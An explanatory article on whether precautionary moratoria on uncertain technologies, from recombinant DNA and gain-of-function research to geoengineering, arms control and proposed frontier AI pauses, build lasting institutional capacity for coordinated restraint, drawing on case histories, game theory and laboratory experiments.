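# Do precautionary moratoria on uncertain technologies build lasting capacity for coordinated restraint?

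## What a moratorium is and what lasting capacity would mean

A moratorium is a declared temporary stop to a defined activity. Scientists, research funders, governments and companies have all called moratoria on new technologies before anyone knew how dangerous they were, usually to study the risk and write rules during the pause. In some cases the danger later turned out to be slight. Coordinated restraint means that several actors hold back from something each could do, expecting the others to do the same. Researchers have studied whether institutions that have paused once find such restraint easier the next time much less than they have studied whether pauses averted harm.

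Whether moratoria build lasting capacity for restraint affects how much a precaution against an uncertain risk is worth. Pauses can do harm, for instance by delaying treatments. If averted harm is the only benefit, a pause over a false alarm (a warning of a harm that never comes, or proves much smaller than feared) is a pure loss. If the pause also leaves behind inspectors, rules and a habit of keeping agreements that help against the next danger, these offset some of the loss. But each false alarm could also make the next warning harder to act on. The question has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where the developer Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

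### Definition

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant imperial permission to delay paying a debt. The legal scholars Herzog and Parson place the modern version halfway between consent and prohibition in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016). When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume, with or without controls, or stop for good. They describe a moratorium by its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what ends it, which may be a date, an outside event or a vote.

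The US government's October 2014 announcement of a funding pause includes all of these. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It bound every federal agency and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, but agency heads could waive it for work "urgently necessary" to public health or national security.

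*Germline genome editing*, discussing proposals to suspend the editing of human embryos, argues that a moratorium must, strictly speaking, have an end date or an end condition. Politicians use the word more loosely. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan separates true moratoria from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His main example of the latter is the series of limits that Congress placed on federal money for fetal research, which expired and came up for renewal only because funding laws do. By contrast, Herzog and Parson count the European Union's suspension of approvals for genetically modified crops as a moratorium, although the EU's official position was that none had ever existed. Twelve member states announced in 1999 that they would suspend approvals, and the first approval under new rules came in 2004.

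### Who imposes it

**Researchers** can stop their own work within weeks and without anyone's permission. Because they adopt the pause themselves, they have little to enforce it with except the opinion of colleagues, though that can be enough for most of them. Cook-Deegan judges that research moratoria generally work well but that isolated individuals may violate them.

**Funders** can restrain research only by withholding money, so they cannot stop work that others pay for. The Salk Institute created human-pig fetuses while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had a moratorium on funding research on part-human animal embryos. According to *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras*, the institute relied largely on private foundations. When work goes ahead without the funder's money, the funder also stops hearing about it, which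 is a worse problem. Fertility clinics continued in vitro fertilization research while federal money was unavailable, and in Cook-Deegan's account the government lost its means of controlling or even monitoring the research as a result.

Legislatures can bind everyone in their territory, including people with private funding, but they must specify in advance what they forbid. Cook-Deegan gives the example of a technique for preventing children from inheriting a disease of the mitochondria, the small structures in cells that carry a few of their own genes. German law made inherited genetic changes a crime and very probably covered this technique too, although lawmakers had been thinking of something quite different. An American advisory committee had said only that it would not "at present" consider such proposals, so it could have reversed its position with an announcement.

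Moratoria that states adopt through treaty bodies or parallel declarations vary in legal force. Some are legally binding on the states that join. Many are political promises, and Cleobury (2024) notes in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* that a government can revoke such a promise at any time and that it seldom comes with verification (outside checks on compliance). Even legally binding moratoria leave gaps. Neither the United States nor Russia was a party to the London Protocol on ocean dumping when its parties adopted an amendment against marine geoengineering in 2013.

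A single company can pause without anyone else's agreement, but Anthropic conceded, in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. Companies that agree to stop together risk breaking competition law, since a court might treat their agreement as a restriction of output among competitors, which Lawfare describes as illegal in itself under US antitrust doctrine. *Coordinated Pausing* therefore proposes several versions of an AI pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In others, they agree among themselves or submit to a shared auditor, and in the strictest, the law requires them to stop.

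Moratoria also differ in purpose. Herzog and Parson distinguish those that manage a risk, those that mark a truce or a partial victory in a moral conflict, and those that keep negotiators from provoking each other while they bargain. A pause meant to manage a risk can end once somebody has assessed the risk, but an assessment is often not enough to end a moratorium that arose from a moral conflict. During the moratorium on commercial whaling, scientists reported repeatedly that whalers could hunt some species without endangering them. The reports didn't settle the dispute because many opponents thought killing whales was wrong at any level of risk.

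### Four technologies

Most of the evidence about precautionary pauses on uncertain technologies comes from four fields.

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974, scientists halted certain experiments with it because they feared the experiments might create new health hazards. From 1976, NIH safety guidelines governed the work.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. The dispute is over experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or harmful. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused some of this work until January 2013, and a federal funding pause followed in 2014.

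Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Scientists were arguing over a moratorium in 2015, three years before a researcher in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited children.

Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight or fertilizing the ocean so that it takes up more carbon dioxide. Nobody has done it on a scale that would alter the climate, so the limits adopted so far have mainly affected field tests.

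### What would count as capacity

*The Closing Window* (2026) defines the capacity worth preserving as major governments' ability to impose sufficient restrictions on advanced AI if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls securing that ability "building the brakes". More broadly, restraint capacity covers the rules, bodies, monitoring, enforcement and shared expectations that outlast one pause and make another easier. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists similar elements for AI emergencies, including commitments made beforehand, shared protocols and standing forums for coordination.

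A rule can outlast the institution needed to apply it. US regulations of the 1970s allowed federal funding of in vitro fertilization research only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. The board lost its budget to another commission and closed in 1980. The rule remained in force, so the review requirement became a ban on funding that nobody had voted for. Counting surviving rules would overstate lasting capacity in this case, because the government had lost the ability to decide which research to fund.

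Five questions separate the parts, and each can be put to any pause:

1. Did rules or bodies last? A body that still meets and can still say yes or no counts for more than a text.
2. Could anyone see a breach? A nuclear explosion gives itself away, whereas outsiders find it hard to tell whether a country has really stopped making fissile material for weapons.
3. Did anyone answer the breaches? The answer need not be a legal penalty. Lost grants and a ruined reputation are serious matters to a scientist.
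4. Did trust grow, both among those who paused and between them and the public?
5. Did anyone use what the pause left behind to deal with a new risk?

The fifth test is the hardest to pass. A pause could pass the first four and still produce only good regulation of one technology, which is worth having but does not make an institution better at restraint in general. At least one case may be a real transfer of capacity, since the NIH committee for recombinant DNA later reviewed human gene therapy. But gene therapy was a closely related use of the same technique, under the same funder.

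### Three rival answers

The hopeful view is that pausing builds capacity. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post from mid-2026, argues that the machinery built for a first pause makes a second much easier, and that people who have watched one happen stop believing it is impossible. It adds that nobody should want to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. Cleobury offers some support from arms control. The longer the nuclear powers have refrained from testing, the more a test would damage them politically, because other states have come to expect restraint. But in his other example, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have moratoria on producing fissile material for weapons, and these have failed to bring China and Pakistan into treaty negotiations.

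The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* makes a weaker claim related to the hopeful view. It argues that each time both sides observe a restraint, they add to a thin track record from which deeper cooperation can grow. But this claim is about restraints that already serve each side's own interest, such as a military not letting its systems escalate without authorization. The paper contrasts these with a pause, which requires trust from the start.

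A second answer is that whatever a pause leaves behind would have come anyway. This view has fewer advocates, but it should be the starting assumption. Herzog and Parson themselves conclude that the processes running under a moratorium (risk assessments, negotiations and the drafting of rules) produce most of the results, while the moratorium provides time and a setting. In the European crop case, it was clear by the late 1990s that the existing directive needed revision, so the new rules that came during the suspension might have come without it.

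Another view is that pauses use up trust and provoke backlash. *AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes two forms of this view, the belief that an early pause would waste a limited stock of "pausing credit" and the fear that the public will turn against all safety work if AI is paused and no dire danger appears. Carlsmith, who favours building the capacity for restraint, also worries that badly judged or badly executed restraint could polarize people without improving safety. One commenter on the post thought there was a roughly even chance that an early pause makes a later one more likely. Another pointed to the Covid restrictions, after which some people became more hostile to such measures, and suggested that a first attempt helps only if people still think afterwards that it was fair and worked.

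The phrase "pausing credit" conflates two scarce things. One is goodwill, and the other, as another commenter observed, is the lead that a pausing developer has over rivals who carry on. A developer can lose that lead even if everybody admires the pause. Losing the lead is reason enough for a company to refuse to pause, but only a loss of goodwill would show that pausing damages the capacity to pause.

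All of these answers can be partly true of the same case. A pause may leave behind a competent committee but also an angry public, or it may strengthen restraint among scientists while private firms learn to keep their work out of view.

### Why the question is hard to settle

There are very few moratoria to study. Herzog and Parson found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two cases, and their own search found twelve, from Antarctic territorial claims to human cloning. Only two of the twelve were clear examples of a pause for managing risk. Herzog and Parson judged the recombinant DNA pause highly effective and the virus research pauses less so. Two cases with different results cannot support much of a generalization.

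The selection is also skewed towards famous cases. Herzog and Parson required that a moratorium had taken effect, had drawn significant debate in the United States or internationally, and had an adequate literature. Those requirements are sensible for a legal study, but they exclude pauses that fizzled out quietly and proposals that nobody adopted, which is why the proposed moratorium on heritable genome editing was left out. According to *Trust in Science*, many people regard the 1975 Asilomar conference, which ended the recombinant DNA pause, as a success story, and some of the scientists behind it later invoked it as the precedent for genome editing. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* also begins its account of how to govern sunlight reflection with the same 1974 pause. This one episode has influenced other fields so heavily that later pauses hardly count as independent tests.

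Memory can also make people too pessimistic about restraint. Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people remember the dangerous weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget those that nobody built, among them radiological "death dust" and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Observers then tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Maas grants that motives are hard to establish, and that cost or bureaucratic infighting often explains what looks like prudence. His cases show that restraint happens more often than people think, but they provide little evidence about whether one act of restraint led to another.

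There is also no control group. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, could study how eight years of restricted federal funding affected a scientific field because published papers can be counted. But researchers cannot measure an institution's readiness to restrain the next technology until that technology arrives, and by then much else has changed.

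The remaining question is what would have happened without the pause. An institution that follows a pause may not have been caused by it, because the same alarm can produce both. The alternative to a pause may also be some other form of regulation rather than inaction. In 1977, when recombinant DNA research was already under NIH guidelines, observers in Washington thought legislation was inevitable and argued only about its content. Without the scientists' earlier pause and the guidelines that came out of it, the United States might have ended up with a stricter law and more formal capacity, or with a clumsy law that researchers learned to evade.

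The terms of a pause sometimes help show whether it led to a later policy. Under the 2014 funding pause, the suspended work could not restart until the government adopted a new policy, so it is easier to believe that the pause led to the policy than it would be if a committee had been created some years later. Even so, the government announced that pause in response to safety lapses at its own laboratories, and those lapses might well have led to a new policy without the pause.

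## Theory: how one pause could help or hinder the next

Because there are so few cases, it helps to work out beforehand which effects of one pause could still matter when someone proposes another. Game theory gives the most precise answers. Political scientists add accounts of how norms spread between states and why governments seldom restrain a technology early. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrations, not estimates.

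### Repeated play

In a simple model, two laboratories, companies or states each choose whether to race ahead with a risky activity or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because racing gives a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3.

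Players who expect to meet again can, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, reward or punish each other's earlier moves. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and from then on always races. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is low for impatient players and for those who doubt there will be a next round. Keeping the pause brings 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

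δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A pause can therefore help the next one simply by persuading the players that another will follow. Scientists who depend on the same funder and journals for a whole career probably have a high δ, while a start-up that must show results before its money runs out has a low one.

The calculation assumes that everyone notices a breach at once. If a breach has only a probability q of being noticed in the round when it happens, the threshold for δ becomes 1/(1 + q). With q at one half, δ must be at least 0.67, and with q at one quarter, at least 0.8. If nobody can ever see a breach, patience is never enough. So a pause that creates inspectors or reporting rules that remain in place afterward makes later restraint easier, even if nobody has become more trusting.

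A high enough δ makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to race will still race, however much they care about the future. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reviewed laboratory experiments and concluded that people cooperate at high rates only when cooperating is still worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do.

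### Learning that others hold back

Skyrms (2001) argues in *The Stag Hunt* that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, the stag hunt, rather than solving it. The difficulty in a stag hunt, which economists also call an assurance game, is trust. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

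Suppose two rivals each get 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is now worse than joint restraint, perhaps because the racer would suffer from an accident too. Each rival wants to keep a pause if the other does, but not alone. If p is the chance that the other restrains, the expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if p is at least 2/3.

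An earlier pause can move p across that line. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be steady, keeping nine pauses in ten, or opportunistic, keeping three in ten. Before any pause, p is 0.6, so neither side would pause unprompted. Then a public scare pushes both into a first pause, and the rival keeps it. The chance that the rival is steady rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises p to 0.75 as well, enough for a second pause without a scare. If the rival had broken the first pause, p would have fallen to about 0.38.

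A rival's compliance with one pause is strong evidence of what it will do in the next only if it had a real choice. The evidence is weak if a law or the loss of a grant forced the rival to stop, or if it had no experiments ready to run. Participants may therefore learn least about each other from the pauses that are easiest to secure.

Larger groups need much more trust. Skyrms recalls David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. If one racer among five rivals is enough to spoil a pause, and the five decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to hold back before restraint is the better choice.

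Game theorists have little to say about how a group that distrusts restraint comes to trust it. In the standard imitation models that Skyrms describes, a population in which nobody cooperates returns to that state after any small departure. He finds two ways out. The first is a central player who deals with everybody and seldom changes strategy. If that player starts cooperating, the others probably follow within two rounds, and they probably also follow if it stops. A dominant research funder could fill this role. The second is for players to choose their partners, since cooperators then find each other, do well and attract imitators. An earlier pause could help here by showing which participants would be good partners in the next one.

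Declared moratoria also differ from these games because the parties talk first. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) derives a separate critical value of δ for players who can communicate before choosing.

### Bodies and precedents that remain

The first pause may involve setup costs that later pauses can avoid. Suppose a monitoring body costs 5 to set up and 1 to run for the length of a pause, and each pause brings benefits of 4. The first pause results in a net loss of 2, while a second pause using the same body results in a net gain of 3. The second pause achieves this gain only if the body still exists and has the skills that the new risk requires.

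Arms control offers examples of such leftovers. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes how joint experiments led the United States and the Soviet Union to new conclusions about their instruments' ability to detect nuclear tests. It also reports that European agreements on military openness from the end of the Cold War kept reducing risks after relations with Russia worsened. But instruments for detecting explosions are no use in a virology laboratory. Procedures, such as those for arranging a visit or handling a disputed finding, are more likely to carry over to an unrelated technology.

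A pause can also change what people think is proper. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its life into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some states to adopt the norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly because they want to conform and be respected. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The second stage rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Twenty states had granted women the vote by 1930, some eighty years after the campaign began, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt a norm. Britain and France both produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that produced none.

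Many norms never reach the tipping point. A new norm has a better chance when campaigners can present it as related to an accepted one. The prohibition of chemical weapons, for example, was helped by an older prohibition of poison. But somebody has to make the connection. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support under that name, because many people valued male circumcision. They won far more when they called the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. By the same reasoning, an old moratorium becomes a precedent only if somebody argues convincingly that the new technology resembles the old one, and opponents can argue that it does not.

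Precautionary norms probably start at a disadvantage. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the causal chain from act to injury is short. The harms that a precautionary moratorium is meant to prevent are often conjectural, and the causal chain is long.

They also treat a violator's attempt to justify a breach as evidence that a norm exists. The United States explained at length why it had to keep land mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. If a defector from a pause feels obliged to justify the breach, that is likewise some evidence that the pause left a shared standard behind.

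### How a pause can make the next one harder

Some rules survive without anyone enforcing them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends not to act on an opponent's violations, in order to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after the opponent has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that means getting 0 while the other side gets 5. An unenforced rule can also weaken later restraint, because governments that wrongly believe the problem is under control have less reason to pay for monitoring.

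Breaches do further damage if the defector keeps the gains. In the repeated game, the threat of a payoff of 1 in every later round sustains restraint. When a scientist breaks a pause and keeps the discovery, the job and the fame, onlookers learn that a defector can collect the payoff of 5 and escape punishment. Restraint can then collapse altogether. The think tank CNAS (2022) counts attempted limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities among the failures of arms control, though the ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far.

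Yet Egel and Vaynman argue that cheating need not spoil later agreements. The Soviet Union broke two arms treaties of the 1970s, in one case by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk. The two superpowers still agreed in 1987 to ban a whole class of missiles, two years before they dealt with the violations. Newer agreements allow a measured response to a breach, such as sanctions that return automatically, so a single breach doesn't have to end the agreement. This suggests that real agreements can work with a milder punishment than the endless racing in the simple game. But both superpowers had strong reasons to limit missiles, and a research field with weaker reasons for restraint might not recover as well from a breach.

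Backlash comes from those who lost from the pause. In the first game, both players got 3 from joint restraint, but payoffs are seldom so even. If one company gets only 1.5, because the paused work was most of its business, it needs a δ of at least (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1), or 0.875, to keep the pause. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, describes a similar division between states. When a technology is new, a few countries hold most of the capacity and want rules that leave them free, while countries without that capacity want protection from the technology's risks. The actors that lose most from a pause are therefore often those with the most power to block the next one. After a false alarm, they can also say that they lost the money for nothing.

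A false alarm also costs the people who raised it some credibility. Suppose that half of all warners are reliable, and right 60% of the time, while the other half are unreliable and right 10% of the time. Officials cannot tell which kind they are listening to, so they give a new warning a 35% chance of being right. They pause, investigate and find no danger. A reliable warner is wrong 40% of the time and an unreliable one 90%, so the chance that this warner is reliable is now

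(0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31,

down from 0.50. The chance that the same warner is right next time falls from 35% to about 25%.

Whether that changes what officials do depends on how bad the harm would be compared with the pause. If the harm would be three times as bad as the pause that prevents it, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above one in three, so officials would heed the first warning and ignore the second. If the harm would be more than ten times as bad, they should heed every warning, however many earlier ones were false, because even an unreliable warner is right one time in ten.

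Officials should trust a warner less only if someone has established that the danger was absent. When a pause prevents the harm, the result is as uneventful as if the warning had been mistaken, and people who call it a false alarm are penalizing a correct warning. One harmless outcome is also weak evidence against a warner who put the chance of harm at one in ten.

### Acting early enough

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe his 1980 argument that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

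A moratorium holds a technology at the stage where it is easy to control while researchers learn about its effects, which seems to answer the Collingridge dilemma directly. However, *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that many effects become evident only as people deploy a technology and scale it up. A complete stop may therefore keep control possible but prevent researchers from learning about those effects. Pausing to learn works best where researchers can study the danger without doing what they have paused, for example by testing whether a weakened organism survives outside the laboratory.

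Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as inescapable. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticized it himself, and the paper questions its assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. In Genus and Stirling's account, he advised people to avoid depending on any one technology and to favour decisions they can correct later. He also thought that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes might concern a whole class of similar decisions. If so, what an institution learns from one pause could help it with a technology it has never seen.

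Rabitz is more pessimistic about the lasting effects of early action. In his account, states can agree only on shallow rules at first, because they are uncertain about the technology and some have much more of it than others. By the time they could agree on more, industries and institutions have grown up around those rules, so states add new rules on top of them. Nuclear safety rules began largely as non-binding standards. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, states adopted a series of binding conventions, but in Rabitz's reading these mostly turned existing practice into law. A hurried pause could likewise leave poor rules in place for a long time.

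Governments are slowest to act early when a technology has military uses. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) attributes this to secrecy. The leading state hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs, so the leader cannot tell how close they are and has no reason to bargain away an advantage that looks safe. By the time it finds out, the weapon is usually emerging or already in service. The exceptions are unusually far-sighted states that expect their lead to be short. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, two little-known cases (weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems) and data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

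A summary of an earlier version, the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow*, instead describes anticipatory bans as far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, and as a hedge that pessimistic leaders adopt even without trust or verification. In both versions, states ban a weapon early because they worry about their own future position. A previous pause would not obviously increase that worry, but it could help by leaving rivals better informed about each other's progress.

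States have good reasons to refuse that information. Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing a state to attack, and that often no level of inspection does both. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had no weapons to hide, because it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits applied only to large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

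Informal restraint can nevertheless lead to formal agreements. Vaynman argues in a later book that when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict, states that had relied on informal understandings protect themselves with lightly monitored agreements. In that account, earlier restraint prepares the way for a formal agreement, but new uncertainty prompts it.

### If the danger proves unreal

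The theories disagree most about a pause that everyone complied with but that turned out to be unnecessary. Some predictions in the table extend theories that were not developed with false alarms in mind.

| Theory | Prediction after a false alarm | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | Later restraint is easier if the pause showed that breaches come to light and cost something. The reality of the danger is irrelevant. | The same actors keep a well-monitored pause, then race at the next risk |
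| Assurance | Actors trust each other more, which helps as long as they fear the next danger | Actors who kept a voluntary pause trust each other no more than before |
| Credibility | The same warners get less of a hearing, except where the possible harm is enormous | Officials heed the next warning just as readily |
| Norms | A norm against the activity fades, while a norm of checking first may survive | Scientists drop the habit of checking along with the ban |
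| Lock-in (Rabitz) | Rules written for the feared danger stay and harden | Governments rewrite the rules once they know the activity is safe |
| Secrecy (Canfil) | Nothing changes unless rivals learned about each other's progress | States that learned nothing about their rivals agree to the next limit early |
| Collingridge | The pause was an affordable mistake, provided that somebody could lift it | The pause proves impossible to lift, or does lasting damage |

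One pause can have several of these effects at once. It can raise trust in other actors but lower trust in warnings, and the gain does not always make up for the loss. In the assurance game, a player who expects the other to hold back does the same, because joint restraint brings 4 and racing alone brings 3. Suppose a false alarm convinces both players that racing is safe, and they now value racing alone at 5. Racing then brings more whatever the other does, so in a single encounter even a player certain of the rival's restraint will race. Trust becomes useful again only if the players expect to keep meeting, with a δ of at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2), or one-third.

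## Experiments and field studies on precedent, temporary rules and false alarms

Real moratoria have no control group, but experimenters can create one by having people play games for money. They give some groups a history of successful cooperation, or a rule backed by fines that later lapses, then watch what those groups do once nothing obliges them to cooperate. Most of the players are students, the sums are small, and the experimenters usually track behavior for only a few minutes afterward.

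### Whether cooperation carries over

A successful first pause might set a precedent, so that people hold back the next time because they expect others to do so again. Camerer and Knez (2000), in *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, tested this idea on pairs of students. The pairs first played a "weak-link" game, a relative of the stag hunt, in which each player picked a number from 1 to 7 and both players' earnings depended on the lower number. If both picked 7, each earned $1.30, but a player who picked 7 when the partner picked 1 earned only $0.10. The pairs then played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same seven numbers, in which 7 was the most cooperative choice and 1 the most selfish.

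Every pair was picking 7 by the second round of the weak-link game. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma that followed, 17 of the 24 players picked 7 again, compared with 6 of 20 in a control group whose first game had also been a prisoner's dilemma. Twenty of the 24 predicted that their partner would pick 7, so they seem to have carried over an expectation about the other person and not just a preference for 7. The effect weakened with play, and by the fifth round only 9 of the 24 were still picking 7.

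The effect of the precedent nearly disappeared when the choices were relabeled. For other pairs of players, Camerer and Knez cut the prisoner's dilemma to three choices, numbered 1 to 3, with the same payoffs as the old 1, 4 and 7. Half of the players who came from the weak-link game now started with the most cooperative choice, compared with 42% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Apparently, people had carried the precedent over because the two games looked alike, and similar incentives alone were not enough. If moratoria work the same way, a pause in one branch of biology could help with restraint in the next branch but do very little for a technology that people put in a different category.

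Groups of three found the weak-link game much harder, and only one of seven new trios settled on 7. But when the experimenters added a third player to four successful pairs and told the newcomer how the pair had played, all four trios picked 7 in every round. Camerer and Knez report that Weber later built groups of twelve this way, provided that newcomers joined slowly. When players could set the pace themselves, they let people in too fast and cooperation broke down. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to start a pause among a few laboratories and widen it, though the newcomers joined the same game rather than facing a new risk.

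Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether such effects carry over to games less like the original. They had 96 students play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas under one of two conditions. In the favourable condition, each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and exploiting a cooperative partner earned 5 instead of the 4 for cooperating. In the unfavourable condition, the chance was 1/8 and exploitation earned 6. In theory, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 0.25 with the first payoffs and 0.4 with the second, so it could survive only in the favourable condition. The students then played one-off games with anonymous partners. When they could share money with someone who had no say in the split, students from the favourable condition gave away 22.7% on average, and those from the unfavourable condition gave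 9.5%.

The effect also appeared online among 237 Americans, who gave 27.4% or 16.5%, depending on their condition, to recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. In a separate experiment with 122 students, those from the favourable condition were also more willing to spend their own money to punish people who had treated a third person selfishly. This matters for restraint because someone has to be willing to respond to breaches.

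There was no neutral group, however, so the difference could mean that good conditions made people more generous or that bad ones made them meaner. The first would suggest that a pause that holds builds willingness to cooperate, and the second that a race nobody stops erodes it. Peysakhovich and Rand measured behaviour straight after less than twenty minutes of play, and they cite two other experiments in which cooperation decayed quickly once the conditions stopped supporting it. The effect also came mainly from people who got at least one of three trick arithmetic questions wrong, a common measure of how far someone relies on intuition. Among those who got all three right, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Government officials and company boards usually have weeks and lawyers to help them decide about a pause, so habit probably influences them less.

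### Temporary rules

Many moratoria are compulsory, at least for anyone who needs the funder's money. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, examined how a compulsory rule affects behavior it does not cover. In groups of four, 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich played two identical games side by side for twenty rounds. In each game, a player had 20 points to keep or put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In some groups, one of the two games had a rule that anyone who put in less than a set minimum lost all income from that game for the round.

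Compared with groups that had no rule, a rule with the minimum fixed at 20 raised contributions by 11.1 points in the game it covered and by 3.4 points in the game it did not cover. When groups voted on the minimum themselves, the gains were 8.1 and 3.1 points. In a one-off game played afterwards without enforcement, people who had played under a rule gave more than people who never had, even to strangers.

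The spillover grew over time in groups that voted, and in the same way in groups on which the experimenters imposed the same gradually rising minimum. A government that wants a restriction to influence wider conduct might therefore do better to tighten it gradually, whoever decides on the steps.

Less encouragingly, the imposed rule hardly reduced outright free-riding. In the game the rule didn't cover, players contributed something 78% of the time, against 76% in groups without any rule. The gain came almost entirely from people who would have contributed anyway and now contributed more. That helps when contributions go into a common pot, but extra restraint from people who are already restrained does very little for a pause that one determined defector can ruin.

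Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, separated the effect of a past rule from the effect of how other people behaved under it. Participants played prisoner's dilemmas with a succession of partners, and a random draw before each match decided whether defection would carry a fine. In the later part of the session, people who had faced a fine in the previous match were about 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the current one. Nearly all of this increase came from the previous partner's behaviour. Fines made partners more likely to cooperate, and people whose last partner had cooperated were about 13 points more likely to cooperate in the next match. After accounting for the partner's behaviour, the past fine added only about 1 point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

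The lasting effect was much smaller than the effect of a fine still in force, which raised cooperation by about 36 percentage points. When no fine was in force, only 17% of players cooperated if their previous match had one, compared with 14% if it did not. These figures suggest that an inspectorate that keeps working after a pause would help the next pause far more than good experience of the last one.

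### When rules undermine trust

Other psychologists have found that a temporary rule leaves people worse off. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, argued that penalties can make people think others cooperate only out of self-interest. In their experiments, people who had been through a system of penalties trusted their fellow group members less than people who had not. Where trust was initially high, the penalties also undermined cooperation.

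Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found in two laboratory experiments that cooperation fell significantly when groups lost a system of sanctions (rewards and punishments), and that a loss of trust in others helped explain the fall. They also found that a moral appeal secured as much cooperation as the sanctions did, and that this cooperation was more likely to last. A pause that scientists ask of one another resembles the appeal, and a funding ban resembles the sanctions.

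The findings differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. A fall in cooperation after a rule ends doesn't prove that the rule did harm, because cooperation may still be higher than it would have been without the rule. Engl and Galbiati, with their colleagues, made the comparison with no rule and found a gain. Mulder's result on trust is harder to explain this way, because the people who trusted more had never lived under penalties.

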